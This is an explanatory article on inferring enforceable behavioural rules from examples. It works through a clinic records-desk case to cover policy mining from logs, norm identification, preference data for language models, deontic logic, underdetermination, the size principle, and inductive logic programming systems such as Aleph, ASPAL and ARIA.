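# Inferring enforceable behavioral rules from examples

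## What it means to infer a rule from examples

Inferring a rule from examples means working backwards from a record of what people did to an explicit condition that would have led them to do it. A rule here is a condition that classifies actions as required, allowed, forbidden or preferred. People and institutions follow many unwritten rules, and a newcomer, an auditor or a machine that has to follow them too can only start from whatever record exists. Several fields work on this problem under different names. In computer security it is called policy mining, and the record is a log of who opened which file. Researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of agents, often software, acting in a shared environment) call it norm identification, where a norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow. In the training of language models, the record is a large set of people's choices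 between two answers to the same question.

### A records desk with no written policy

Suppose the staff at a clinic's records desk release a patient's record if the requester already treats the patient and the patient consents, or if there is an emergency. Otherwise, they refuse. There is no written policy, and the staff have never put their rule into words. An outsider has only eight past decisions, with four yes/no facts about each.

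| Case | Requester treats the patient | Patient consents | Emergency | Request on a paper form | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | released |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | refused |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes | released |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | refused |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | released |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | refused |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | released |
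| 8 | no | yes | yes | yes | released |

The staff's rule gives the right decision in all eight cases, and so does "release the record if the request came on a paper form". The staff don't care whether a request is on paper. The second rule fits these eight cases by coincidence, but a reader can't tell that from the table.

Real organisations easily end up in the clinic's position. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, describe permissions that accumulate piecemeal over years while the official documents go out of date, until the log is the only reliable account of who may see what. Their system, LANTERN, mines formal rules from the log with a conventional algorithm, then has a language model restate them in plain language so that managers can compare them with what they meant and correct them. They tested it on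 synthetic data. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, used logs for organisations whose policy is embedded in a program or, as in the clinic, not enforced by a computer at all. But a log also records mistakes and access granted as a favour and then forgotten, so a rule mined from it describes what the organisation did, which may differ from what its managers wanted.

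### When a rule is enforceable

The rule "Release records when appropriate" is compatible with all eight decisions, but it is no use to a new clerk. A rule is enforceable if it is precise enough for someone other than its author to decide whether an act complies.

One can measure how far a written rule falls short of this by giving it to several readers and counting how often they disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) did this with 56 rules adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Five open-source language models judged whether responses in real user conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. Ordinary noise could produce a rate not far below that, since five judges who each independently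 stray from the common reading one time in ten would fail to be unanimous about 41% of the time. But noise of that size can't explain the results for the worst rules, such as "Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which split the models in more than 85% of scenarios.

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts can strike down a law that is too unclear to guide conduct or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. But vagueness is not always a drafting failure. He et al. point out that lawmakers weigh rigid rules, which adapt badly, against broad standards, which handle unforeseen cases better, and that broad standards are tolerable where institutions such as appeal courts police their interpretation. The clinic's rule also contains a broad standard. The table can list "emergency" as yes or no only because somebody has already judged each case, and an outsider who infers the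 rule perfectly still has to learn what the desk staff count as an emergency.

In computer security, "enforceable" has a narrower, formal meaning. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers a monitor that watches a system step by step and halts it just before a violation. Because the monitor sees only the steps taken so far, it can't enforce a policy if deciding whether a step violates it depends on later events or on what might have happened in another run. It can enforce ordinary access control, where the violation is a single attempted operation. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, add that a monitor can observe some events it can't stop. For example, it can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because it can't stop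 time from passing the deadline.

At the clinic, a supervisor at the counter can stop a release that lacks consent. She can see that the desk has missed a two-day deadline for replies, but only after the fact. When deciding on a release, she cannot tell whether it complies with "release only to people who will not misuse the record," however clear the wording. In what follows, a rule is enforceable in the broader sense that another person can tell whether an act complied with it, even if no one can prevent a breach.

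### Obligation, prohibition, permission

Rules about conduct come in three basic kinds, and in the traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, one of them is enough to define the others. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". Then:

- p is forbidden when O(not p);
- p is permitted when it is not the case that O(not p).

Releasing a record is forbidden if the desk is obliged not to release it, and permitted otherwise. Because people break rules, O(p), meaning that p is obligatory, does not imply that p happens, and the fact that p happened does not imply that it was permitted. Anyone inferring rules from conduct has to allow for the possibility that some of the conduct was a breach, such as a clerk giving a file to the patient's cousin.

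The table does not show whether the desk's rule requires staff to release the record or only permits it. They released it in case 1, but even if they did so every time the condition held, both readings would fit. Telling them apart would take a case where the staff could have released a record and chose not to, or a complaint from a doctor who was denied one.

A natural way to write the desk's rule is as a prohibition with exceptions: do not release a record, except to a requester who treats the patient and has the patient's consent, or in an emergency. Such an exception is stronger than the absence of a ban. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, call an act weakly permitted if no rule forbids it and strongly permitted if some rule explicitly allows it. In one of their examples, a customer lets an online shop use personal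 data for shipping, which is an explicit exception to a general prohibition. A record of past releases looks the same under either kind of permission, but the two can differ when the rules change. If the clinic later bans all releases at weekends, an act that was only weakly permitted becomes forbidden, whereas an explicit emergency permission can still apply despite the ban.

Exceptions can have their own exceptions. An emergency might justify opening the file unless the patient has refused in writing, and that refusal might lapse if a child is at risk. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on software agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) suggests that finding the reasons that suspend or restore a norm may be harder than writing the norm itself.

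### Four kinds of evidence

The clinic's table consists of labeled cases, each a situation with a verdict. This is the most convenient kind of evidence because it includes refusals. It omits the reasons and any fact that nobody thought to record. If the staff actually decided by whether they recognised the caller's voice, no method can find that in the table. Blanks cause a subtler problem. Systems that learn logical rules usually treat anything not stated as false, which *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) calls the closed world assumption. If a clerk forgets to tick "consents", such a system treats the blank as a refusal of consent.

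A demonstration is a recorded sequence of actions by someone assumed to know the rules. It shows what the person did, but not which options they ruled out or why. Suppose you watch an experienced clerk for a week. She checks identity, phones the doctor's practice back, prints the record and posts it, but never emails one. Email may be forbidden, or she may find printing quicker. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) recover the missing options by inferring the goal behind a sequence of actions and generating the other plans that would have achieved it. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change in London, although London is on a good route, then transit through London may be prohibited. This inference requires knowing people's goals and the options open to them. In *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, a review of 35 studies, Alcaraz,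 Mualla and colleagues (2026) warn that without this knowledge, rarity is a poor guide to prohibition, since when many actions are possible, most go undone because they are irrelevant.

Sanction signals resolve some of this ambiguity. They are observable reactions, such as a reprimand or a removal, which suggest that somebody has broken a norm. When a supervisor reprimands a clerk for reading a test result over the telephone, an observer can tell that there is a rule, but not whether it concerns telephones, test results, or speaking within earshot of the waiting room. A larger problem is that sanctions are least likely to reveal the norms people follow most consistently. Oren and Meneguzzi call learning from violations difficult, if not impossible, in a group that mostly complies. An observer could provoke sanctions by trying things and seeing who objects, but at a real records desk that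 would mean leaking records. Much of the research on learning norms by watching groups has not been tested in conditions like these. Of the 35 studies in the review, 6 report no experiments and 13 use only toy examples.

For language models, the usual evidence is a set of preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one a person chose. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a pair records the choice but not the rationale, which may have involved several competing considerations. The chosen response may be shorter, kinder and more accurate than the other. The label is also only comparative, so it would be the same whether the person would have forbidden both responses or found both acceptable.

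### The parts of an inference method

Whatever the evidence, the methods have the same working parts, in roughly this order.

1. Evidence: the record itself, here the eight rows, together with any background knowledge the method may use.
2. Rule language: the set of rules that the method can express and therefore find. If the language allows only one fact per rule, the paper form is the only rule that fits the clinic's table, since each of the other three facts fails on at least one row. The staff's rule needs a language with "and" and "or".
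3. Search: a way through the possible rules, which are usually far too many to list. Cropper and Dumančić describe top-down methods, which begin with something too general ("release everything") and add conditions, and bottom-up methods, which begin with something too specific, such as an exact description of case 1, and loosen it.
4. Selection: a choice among the candidates that survive. In policy mining, Kumar and colleagues want rules that cover the accesses in the log and no others, and as few and as simple as possible. On the clinic's table a taste for simplicity favours the paper form, one condition against three.
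5. Application: the use of the rules on new cases. With a logical formula this is mechanical. With principles in ordinary language, such as "prefer the more concise response", something has to decide what each principle implies for a given pair, and something has to combine the answers. Clifford and colleagues name these roles the annotator and the executor, and argue that a bare list of principles is not yet a rule for deciding anything.
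6. Checking: a comparison of the rules with decisions that the method did not see. The share that the rules reproduce is their reconstruction accuracy. A high share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule can match decisions without having guided them.

### Why want a rule at all

The best reason for wanting an explicit rule is that people can read it and find its mistakes, so it is useful even when it is false. If the aim were only to predict what the desk will do next, one could train a classifier, a program that imitates the decisions. Trained on the eight cases, it might well rely on whether the request is on paper, and it would then score perfectly on them. Its knowledge would consist of numerical weights, so nobody at the clinic could see that anything was wrong. If the same mistake were written out as "release if the request is on paper", the manager would notice it on reading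 the sentence. Cropper and Dumančić quote an older demand that scientific theories be "understandable and open to critical analysis", and a policy on medical records ought to meet it too. Alcaraz raises a related complaint that systems that learn behaviour by trial and error cope well with complex settings but give no guarantee of what exactly they have learnt.

The clinic can also amend one clause of a rule when the law changes, whereas a classifier would need new examples. A patient who has been refused can dispute a condition stated in the rule.

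Human choices often depend on many weak considerations, and a short list of rules omits most of them. Clifford and colleagues had language models compress three datasets of preference pairs into lists of about thirty principles, then had a model apply each list to pairs not used in the compression. The model picked the response that people had chosen about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall is probably inconsistency in the human choices, which no rule could reproduce, but the figure does not separate this from the detail lost in compression. The principles also don't account for all of the 65%, because a model applying a vague list fills the gaps with its own preferences.

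## Why the same examples fit many rules

The staff's rule and the paper-form rule are two of the many rules that fit the clinic's eight decisions. Four yes/no facts can combine in 16 ways, and the table covers eight of them. A rule that matches the table can still give either decision for each of the other eight, so 2^8 = 256 rules fit, counting two wordings as one rule if they give the same decision for every combination. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about cases nobody has seen.

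The preference for short rules, which favours the paper-form rule, can be expressed as a prior, a weight given to each rule before any evidence. Suppose the weight halves with every condition in the rule. The paper-form rule has one condition and gets 1/2, while the staff's rule has three and gets 1/8, a ratio of four to one. Both rules predict all eight decisions, so the ratio is the same after the eight cases. More cases in which good grounds and paper forms go together, even eight hundred of them, would not change it. Preferring short rules is usually sensible, because a long enough rule can fit anything, including clerical errors, but here it favours the wrong rule.

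### Choosing a ninth case

The clinic's table contains every combination of treatment, consent and emergency exactly once, with a paper form whenever the grounds for release are good and none otherwise. The two rules therefore disagree on every combination missing from the table, and any of those could be the ninth case that distinguishes them. If a stranger telephones in an emergency and the staff release the record, the paper-form rule is wrong. An auditor who thinks the staff follow the paper-form rule might test it with a form from a treating doctor who has the patient's consent. She might take the release as confirmation, but she would learn nothing from it because both rules predict it.

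When there are more candidate rules, some questions are better than others. The table below adds two rules that also fit all eight cases and shows what each rule implies for three new requests. The stranger neither treats the patient nor has consent.

| Rule: release if... | Stranger telephones in an emergency | Stranger hands in a form, no emergency | Treating doctor telephones with consent, no emergency |
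|---|---|---|---|
| the request is on a paper form | refuse | release | refuse |
| the staff's rule is met | release | refuse | release |
| there is an emergency or a paper form | release | release | refuse |
| the staff's rule is met and there is a paper form | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Asking about the doctor's call identifies the rule if the answer is "release", but a refusal leaves three candidates. Asking about both strangers always identifies the rule, because each answer removes half of the remaining candidates. In general, the most informative yes/no question divides the remaining weight most evenly. At best each answer halves the candidates, so four rules take two questions and 256 rules take eight. The table is missing exactly eight combinations, so an auditor who rules nothing out in advance must ask about every one.

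In *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023), 54 children, aged about nine on average, and 50 adults tried to discover hidden causal rules by designing and running their own tests. The children ran more elaborate tests and guessed substantially more complex rules than the adults did, so the preference for short rules may be weaker in some learners than in others.

### When the record contains only permitted acts

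Suppose the clinic had recorded only the releases. The log would have five rows, and the rule "release everything" would fit them all. Access logs and demonstrations by people who follow the rules also often contain only permitted actions.

E. Mark Gold analysed the problem for language learning in 1967. In his model, a learner receives an endless stream of sentences from a language and guesses a grammar after each one. Every sentence in the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

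The same argument applies to rules. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of request, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the rule permits either all of them or only those on some finite list. A learner that succeeds for every finite list must eventually guess "only 1" if it keeps seeing only kind 1, or it would fail on that list. If kind 2 is then mixed in, it must eventually guess "only 1 and 2". If each new kind is added once the learner has guessed the current list, the endless stream includes every kind. It is therefore a valid set of examples for the rule that permits everything, yet the learner never settles on a guess. With labeled refusals, the learner can succeed by guessing "everything" until it sees a refusal, and from then on guessing the list of kinds it has seen permitted so far.

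A real clinic handles finitely many kinds of request, so Gold's theorem does not strictly apply. A learner who always guesses the narrowest rule covering the releases so far will be right once every permitted kind has appeared. That can take years, and until then the guessed rule forbids releases the staff would allow. But a learner who guesses too wide a rule is worse off, because no release will ever contradict that rule.

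### The size principle

Gold required success on every possible stream, however unhelpful its order. A learner can do better by assuming something about where the examples come from. Suppose a rule permits k types of action, and each example is an independent random draw from those types, all equally likely. The probability of n particular examples under that rule is then

(1/k)^n,

provided the rule permits all of them, and zero if it forbids any.

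Suppose one rule permits 10 types of action and another permits the same 10 and 30 more. An observer sees three acts, all among the 10. Their probability is 1/1,000 under the narrow rule and 1/64,000 under the wide one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 64 to 1. An observer who initially thought the wide rule ten times as plausible should now favour the narrow one by 6.4 to 1. According to this size principle, the evidence favours the rule that permits the fewest things among those that fit, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. A single act outside the 10 would rule out the narrow rule, unless the observer allows for breaches.

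May (2023) explains the idea with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could give those rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence with ten sides. The six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one to give them, since (10/6)^12 ≈ 460.

This reasoning assumes that the examples are drawn from the set the rule permits, which statisticians call strong sampling. That assumption is often false. Requests may reach the clinic's desk for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the staff then allow or refuse each one. In that case the chance of seeing a particular request is the same whichever rule is true, so k drops out and releases that both rules permit favour neither. Suppose the desk permits 40 types of release but patients only ask for 10 of them.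 After ten releases, an observer who applied the formula anyway would wrongly favour the narrow rule by more than a million to one. The formula can also mislead when staff act out of habit, because a clerk who posts a record every morning is not making a new random draw each day.

### How people judge the scope of a rule

The same reasoning works for violations if k counts the acts that a rule forbids. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses it to explain why people draw fine moral distinctions, such as the one between causing harm and failing to prevent it. A rule against causing an outcome forbids fewer things than a rule against causing or allowing it. If every violation a learner hears about is something a person did, the narrower rule is therefore better supported.

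The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants studied sample violations of a rule and then judged new cases. When the samples had the form "X did A, which caused C", participants extended the rule to similar acts but not to failures to prevent C. They applied the rule to omissions only if the samples included some. Ayars and Nichols (2017) note in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single violation was enough for participants to read the rule this narrowly. The size principle can't easily account for that by itself. If including omissions doubles what the rule forbids, one example favours the narrow rule by only two to one, so participants probably already preferred it.

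Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the principle more directly by changing the size of the group a rule might cover. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 inhabitants, usually divided into two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon (or, in a second round, a hat). A video then picked out four wearers, all from one group, with the words "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether a wearer from the other group and a visitor of a third kind were also breaking the rule. The second column below gives the factor, calculated from the size principle, by which four random violations favour a rule for the sampled group alone over a rule for the whole island.

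| Sampled group's share of the island | Factor favouring the narrow rule | Judged the other group's wearer in breach | Judged the visitor in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 16 | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 1 | 71% | 72% |

The judgments move in the predicted direction, but by much less than the odds justify. At 625 to 1, almost nobody should have extended the rule to the other group, but over a quarter of the answers did. Partington and colleagues found that people were more inclusive than a Bayesian model with no initial preference, and suggest that people may be biased toward rules that apply to everyone. Participants may have doubted that four islanders picked out in a video were a random sample, which would also weaken the inference. In a second study with 120 children, those aged seven and eight responded to group size, while those aged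 five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless.

May points out that the narrow reading is rational only while nothing suggests a wider one, and that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and unanswered emails. *Learning social rules* goes further and questions whether moral rules should rest on sample violations at all. A person can ask what a rule is for, then extend or narrow it to serve that purpose, as legislators do when they close a loophole. In the clinic example, asking about purpose helps but doesn't settle which rule to choose. Protecting patients' privacy explains the consent condition well, but requiring a paper form could also serve a purpose, because the form carries a signature.

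Learners also have to decide about acts that no example covers, and their answer depends heavily on whether they were taught permissions or prohibitions. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm with four barns where the mice have exactly two rules. Half the participants read that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, and half that mice must not visit them. Asked how permissible it was to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6, those taught permissions gave an average of 1.93 and those taught prohibitions 5.74. Both answers make sense if the rules come from a helpful teacher, who would list the permissions when most things are forbidden and the prohibitions when most things are allowed. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, had predicted this pattern from that assumption. They also found that people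 taught one rule of each kind still tended to treat unmentioned acts as permitted, though less so if the act could do harm.

A new clerk given a list of permitted releases will probably refuse everything else, and one given a list of forbidden releases will probably allow the rest. An access log supports neither inference, because nobody chose its entries to teach a rule.

### Rules that no observation can separate

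In the cases so far, a further question would settle which rule applies, but sometimes no such question exists. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues describe norms as constraints on movement through a network of places. In one small network, a traveller going from a to d must pass through either b or c. Every trip that complies with the prohibition "never go to b after a" therefore also complies with the obligation "always go to c after a", and vice versa, so even a thousand observed trips would not change the relative odds of the two rules.

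Rebukes do not help either if both norms concern the next step, because a traveller who goes to b breaks both at once. They could help if the obligation were only to reach c at some point before the end of the journey. Cranefield and colleagues treat that kind of norm as breached only when the journey ends, so a rebuke at b would indicate the prohibition and a rebuke at d would indicate the obligation.

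If somebody opens a third route through e, the two norms are no longer equivalent, because the prohibition allows the new route and the obligation does not. Suppose staff at the clinic's desk can hand a record over at the counter or post it, and they always hand it over. "Never post records" and "always hand records over" are equivalent until the clinic gets email. The difference doesn't matter in practice to an observer who only wants to fit in at the desk as it is now, but it matters a great deal to someone writing the rule into software that will still be in use after email arrives. That person would do better to record both versions than to pick one. Preference data for language models has the same problem when the two responses being compared never differ in some property.

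A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so some pairs of norms differ only in wording. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) gives the example "Don't empty the apple orchard". This norm agrees with "keep apples in the orchard" in every possible environment, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

### Goodman's problem and the need for a prior

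The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that collecting more examples may not settle which rule is right. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, the rule "Follow the staff's rule until the end of next year, then refuse everything" fits every clinic decision in the table and every decision the staff will make this year.

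How simple a rule looks depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Goodman made this point in reply to the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in its definition. If "bleen" is grue with the colours swapped, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". The clinic's preference for the paper form also depends on vocabulary. If the staff had a single word, say "warranted", for requests that meet their rule, then "release if warranted" would have one condition and be just as short as "release if on paper". Goodman proposed trusting predicates with a long record of successful use in predictions, which favours "green" over "grue" but does not help with a new predicate.

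If all 256 rules that fit the clinic's table get equal weight, then for any combination missing from the table, 128 of them release the record and 128 refuse. The eight observed decisions would then give no guidance about a ninth of a new kind. To generalize, a method must exclude some rules or weight them unequally, through its rule language or its prior. It is reasonable to ask its designers to declare both the language and the prior, so that readers can see which rules the method could never have found.

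Cranefield and colleagues specify both the possible norms and their prior. Their language has six forms of norm, which require or forbid visiting a place at the next step, later on, or at any time, and their prior gives every norm the same odds relative to there being no norm. None of the six forms allows an exception, so the observer cannot infer a norm like "never b, except in an emergency" however many trips it watches. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan likewise specify what their prohibitions and obligations may contain, and start new agents with a low prior on every set of norms except the empty one. Even equal weights are a choice, because the same rule can be worded in more than one way. In the network with two routes, a uniform prior over wordings counts "go through c" twice, once as an obligation and once as a prohibition on b.

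A prior can also come from evidence about other rules. Goodman used the term "overhypothesis" for a belief about what kinds of generalization to expect, and Ayars and Nichols tested whether people form overhypotheses about rules. Participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one, then saw ambiguous examples of a new rule. Those who had learned rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to interpret the new rule the same way, and in a second study three such rules had more effect than one. People may therefore learn their usual preference for act-based rules from the rules they encounter, most of which are act-based.

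An auditor can use the same reasoning. If she has visited ten clinics where release depended on consent and none where it depended on stationery, she has good reason to give the staff's rule more initial weight than its length alone would justify. If an eleventh clinic does require paper, because its managers want a signature, that prior would mislead her until she asked what happens when a doctor telephones.

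## Learning logical rules from cases labeled allowed or forbidden

Suppose the auditor learns that the staff release the record when a treating doctor telephones with the patient's consent and there is no emergency. This ninth case rules out the paper form as the desk's only rule. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, can search systematically for the rule that remains. It takes cases labeled, for example, "allowed" or "forbidden" and looks for a short logic program that reproduces the labels.

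### The problem in logical form

The learner starts with three sets. The background knowledge B holds the facts about each case, such as treats(case1) and consents(case1), and any fact missing from B counts as false. The positive examples E⁺ are the conclusions the program should reach, here release(case1) and the other releases. The negative examples E⁻ are the conclusions it should not reach, such as release(case2). The task is to find a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such that

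- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺;
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails": if everything on the left is true, the right must be true as well. Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second. Written as a program, the staff's rule has two clauses:

```
release(R) :- treats(R), consents(R).
release(R) :- emergency(R).
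```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". A request needs to satisfy only one clause, so there is an implied "or" between clauses.

This notation is no better than a table for four yes/no columns, but B can also contain relations and rules. For example, the clinic could state that a doctor treats a patient if the doctor works at the practice where the patient is registered. The learner could then use that relation for any doctor and patient, including people who joined after the log ended, whereas a table would need a separate column for each doctor.

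A language bias defines the rule language. Its most common form is a list of mode declarations, such as these:

```
modeh(1, release(+request))
modeb(1, consents(+request))
modeb(1, sent_by(+request, #person))
```

A "modeh" line specifies what may appear in a clause's conclusion, and a "modeb" line specifies what may appear among its conditions. The number limits how often the condition may appear in a clause. A plus sign requires a variable that the clause already contains, a minus sign allows a new variable, and "#" allows a constant, such as a particular person's name. With the third line, the learner could write "release if Dr Patel sent the request", which might fit the log well but would be useless for every other doctor.

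The bias also keeps the search manageable. A clause can require each of the clinic's four facts, require its absence or ignore it, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible clauses and 3,240 pairs of clauses. With twenty facts, there would be about 3.5 billion single clauses.

### Building the clinic's rule

Learners order clauses from general (few conditions) to specific (many) so that they don't have to test every one. The clause "release if the requester treats the patient" covers case 2, which the staff refused, so the learner must add a condition to it. If a clause doesn't cover a release, adding conditions can't make it cover that release.

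Aleph, an older system that researchers still use widely, combines this ordering with a loop:

1. Pick a release that no clause covers yet.
2. Write down the most specific clause that covers it, called the bottom clause, which contains every permitted condition true of that case.
3. Search the generalizations of the bottom clause, shorter ones first, and keep the one with the best score.
4. Set aside the releases that the new clause covers, and start again.

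By default the score is P − N, the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negatives. Suppose that clauses may not use "not" or cover any refusal. If Aleph starts from case 1, the bottom clause has three conditions: the requester treats the patient, the patient consents, and the request is on paper. The paper condition alone covers five releases and no refusals, while "treats and consents" covers only three releases. Aleph therefore keeps the paper condition and sets those five releases aside. Only the doctor's call remains, and Aleph has to add a second clause, "treats and consents", to cover it.

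The resulting rule, "release if the request is on paper, or if the requester treats the patient and the patient consents", fits all nine cases. The ninth case rules out "on paper" as the whole rule, but not as one clause of it. The staff's rule, which has "emergency" in place of "on paper", is the same length and fits equally well.

A tenth case breaks the tie. A stranger hands in a paper form with no consent and no emergency, and the staff refuse. The scores over all ten cases are now:

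| Clause: release if... | Releases covered (of 6) | Refusals covered (of 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| treats | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| consents | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| emergency | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| paper form | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| treats and consents | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| treats and paper form | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| consents and paper form | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Aleph starts from case 3, an emergency request on paper, and finds the clause "emergency", which covers four releases. That leaves the releases in cases 1 and 9. "Treats and consents" is the only clause in the table that covers both and no refusal, so Aleph adds it and recovers the staff's rule.

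If it starts from case 1 instead, three clauses tie at a score of 3. If it keeps "treats and paper form", it still needs the two correct clauses to cover the remaining cases, so the finished program has three clauses. That program would release a record to a treating doctor who hands in a form without the patient's consent, which the staff would never do. Cropper and Dumančić note that systems which learn one clause at a time can't guarantee the smallest program. A later system, ASPAL, generates every clause that the mode declarations allow and uses a general-purpose solver to find the smallest set that fits the cases. For the ten cases, the staff's rule is smaller than any other set that fits.

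Real logs contain mistakes, so most systems accept a hypothesis that gets a few cases wrong. On the clinic's table, this tolerance would discard the most informative case in the record, the stranger's refusal. In a search from case 1, the paper form scores 4 and "treats and consents" scores 3, so a learner that allows one error would choose the paper form and treat the refusal as a clerk's mistake. Counting covered cases can't distinguish a mistake from a rare, deliberate decision, but the auditor can ask the clerk which it was.

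### Exceptions and defaults

Suppose the clinic lets a patient's written refusal block release in an emergency. The clause "release if there is an emergency" now covers some refusals. The remaining emergency releases may have nothing in common except that no written refusal exists, so the learner needs a condition about an absence:

```
release(R) :- emergency(R), not refused_in_writing(R).
```

In logic programming, "not" usually means negation as failure, where "not p" holds if p can't be proved from the program. For example, a rule can let a clerk release a record unless there is a written refusal. The clerk has permission by default and loses it when a refusal is added. This reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can remove a conclusion. Programs without "not" are monotonic, so adding a fact or a clause never removes a permission.

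The difference matters for learning as well as for use. A monotonic learner can safely set aside a release once a clause covers it. When rules have exceptions, a clause that the learner adds later may cancel that release, so it has to check the whole program against all the cases. Exceptions to exceptions also call for new vocabulary. If a written refusal lapses when a child is at risk, the natural program is:

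```
release(R) :- emergency(R), not blocked(R).
blocked(R) :- refused_in_writing(R), not child_at_risk(R).
```

The clinic's table has no "blocked" column, so the learner has to invent that concept. This is called predicate invention, and most systems can't do it.

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming designed for such rules. A program can have one answer set, several or none, and each answer set is a consistent set of conclusions. The language also has choice rules, which state that something may be true, and hard constraints, which rule out combinations. These suit norms well, since a choice rule can express a permission and a constraint can express a prohibition. ILASP, a family of systems for learning answer set programs, can learn both kinds of rule. Cropper and Dumančić distinguish brave learners, which require at least one answer set to cover the examples, from cautious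 learners, which require every answer set to cover them. Brave learning seems right for a log of permitted acts, because the rules only have to allow what happened.

*Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) uses ASPAL to repair a faulty rulebook instead of learning one from scratch. The system looks for the fewest additions and deletions of rules and conditions that make the rulebook agree with a use case, a sequence of events with the outcome the designer expects. In the paper's example, members of a file-sharing network must share a block of data after each download before they download again, but VIP members are exempt. The faulty rulebook had six rules. It omitted the VIP exemption, and a mistyped variable meant that only downloads from oneself counted. The one use case consisted of a start event and six downloads, of which only the last was a violation.

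The first repair correctly added the exemption but deleted the mistyped condition instead of fixing it, which created violations at every step. The use case had not excluded this because it listed only a few particular violations that should not occur. After the designer specified that no violation should occur before the last download, and that the last one should count as misuse, the system corrected the variable and wrote a new rule defining misuse. The computation took 23 seconds. Corapi and colleagues prove that the method reaches the intended rules if the rule language can express them and the designer eventually supplies every relevant use case. Their experiment shows how much depends on the use cases, since even a seven-event example needed a second attempt.

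### ARIA: exceptions as arguments

Another approach represents exceptions as arguments that attack one another. Alcaraz takes it in ARIA, an algorithm that learns a graph of such attacks from labeled cases. One node, the target, stands for the decision, and each other node stands for a possible fact about the case. A further built-in node can attack the target by default, so that facts which attack this node act as support for the decision. For the clinic, three attacks are enough:

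- "no emergency" attacks "release";
- "treats the patient" attacks "no emergency";
- "no consent" attacks "treats the patient".

To decide a case, ARIA removes the nodes that are false in it. It then accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose a treating doctor asks without consent and there is no emergency. Nothing attacks "no consent", so it defeats "treats the patient". "No emergency" then stands and defeats "release", and the desk refuses. If the patient had consented, "treats the patient" would survive and defeat "no emergency", and the desk would release the record. The exception for written refusals can be added with one more attack on "release", and the exception for a child at risk with an attack on the refusal, without inventing a concept like "blocked" for either.

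The search begins with the target alone and changes one attack at a time. It tries to minimize

errors + (number of attacks) / (number of possible nodes)²,

so that one error always outweighs any number of attacks, and the smaller of two equally accurate graphs wins. The clinic's four yes/no facts give eight nodes, to which ARIA adds the target and the default attacker, making ten. On the original eight cases the staff's rule scores 0.03. A graph in which "not on paper" attacks "release" scores 0.01 and wins. ARIA has the same taste for short rules as the clause learners, and it needs the same extra cases to correct it.

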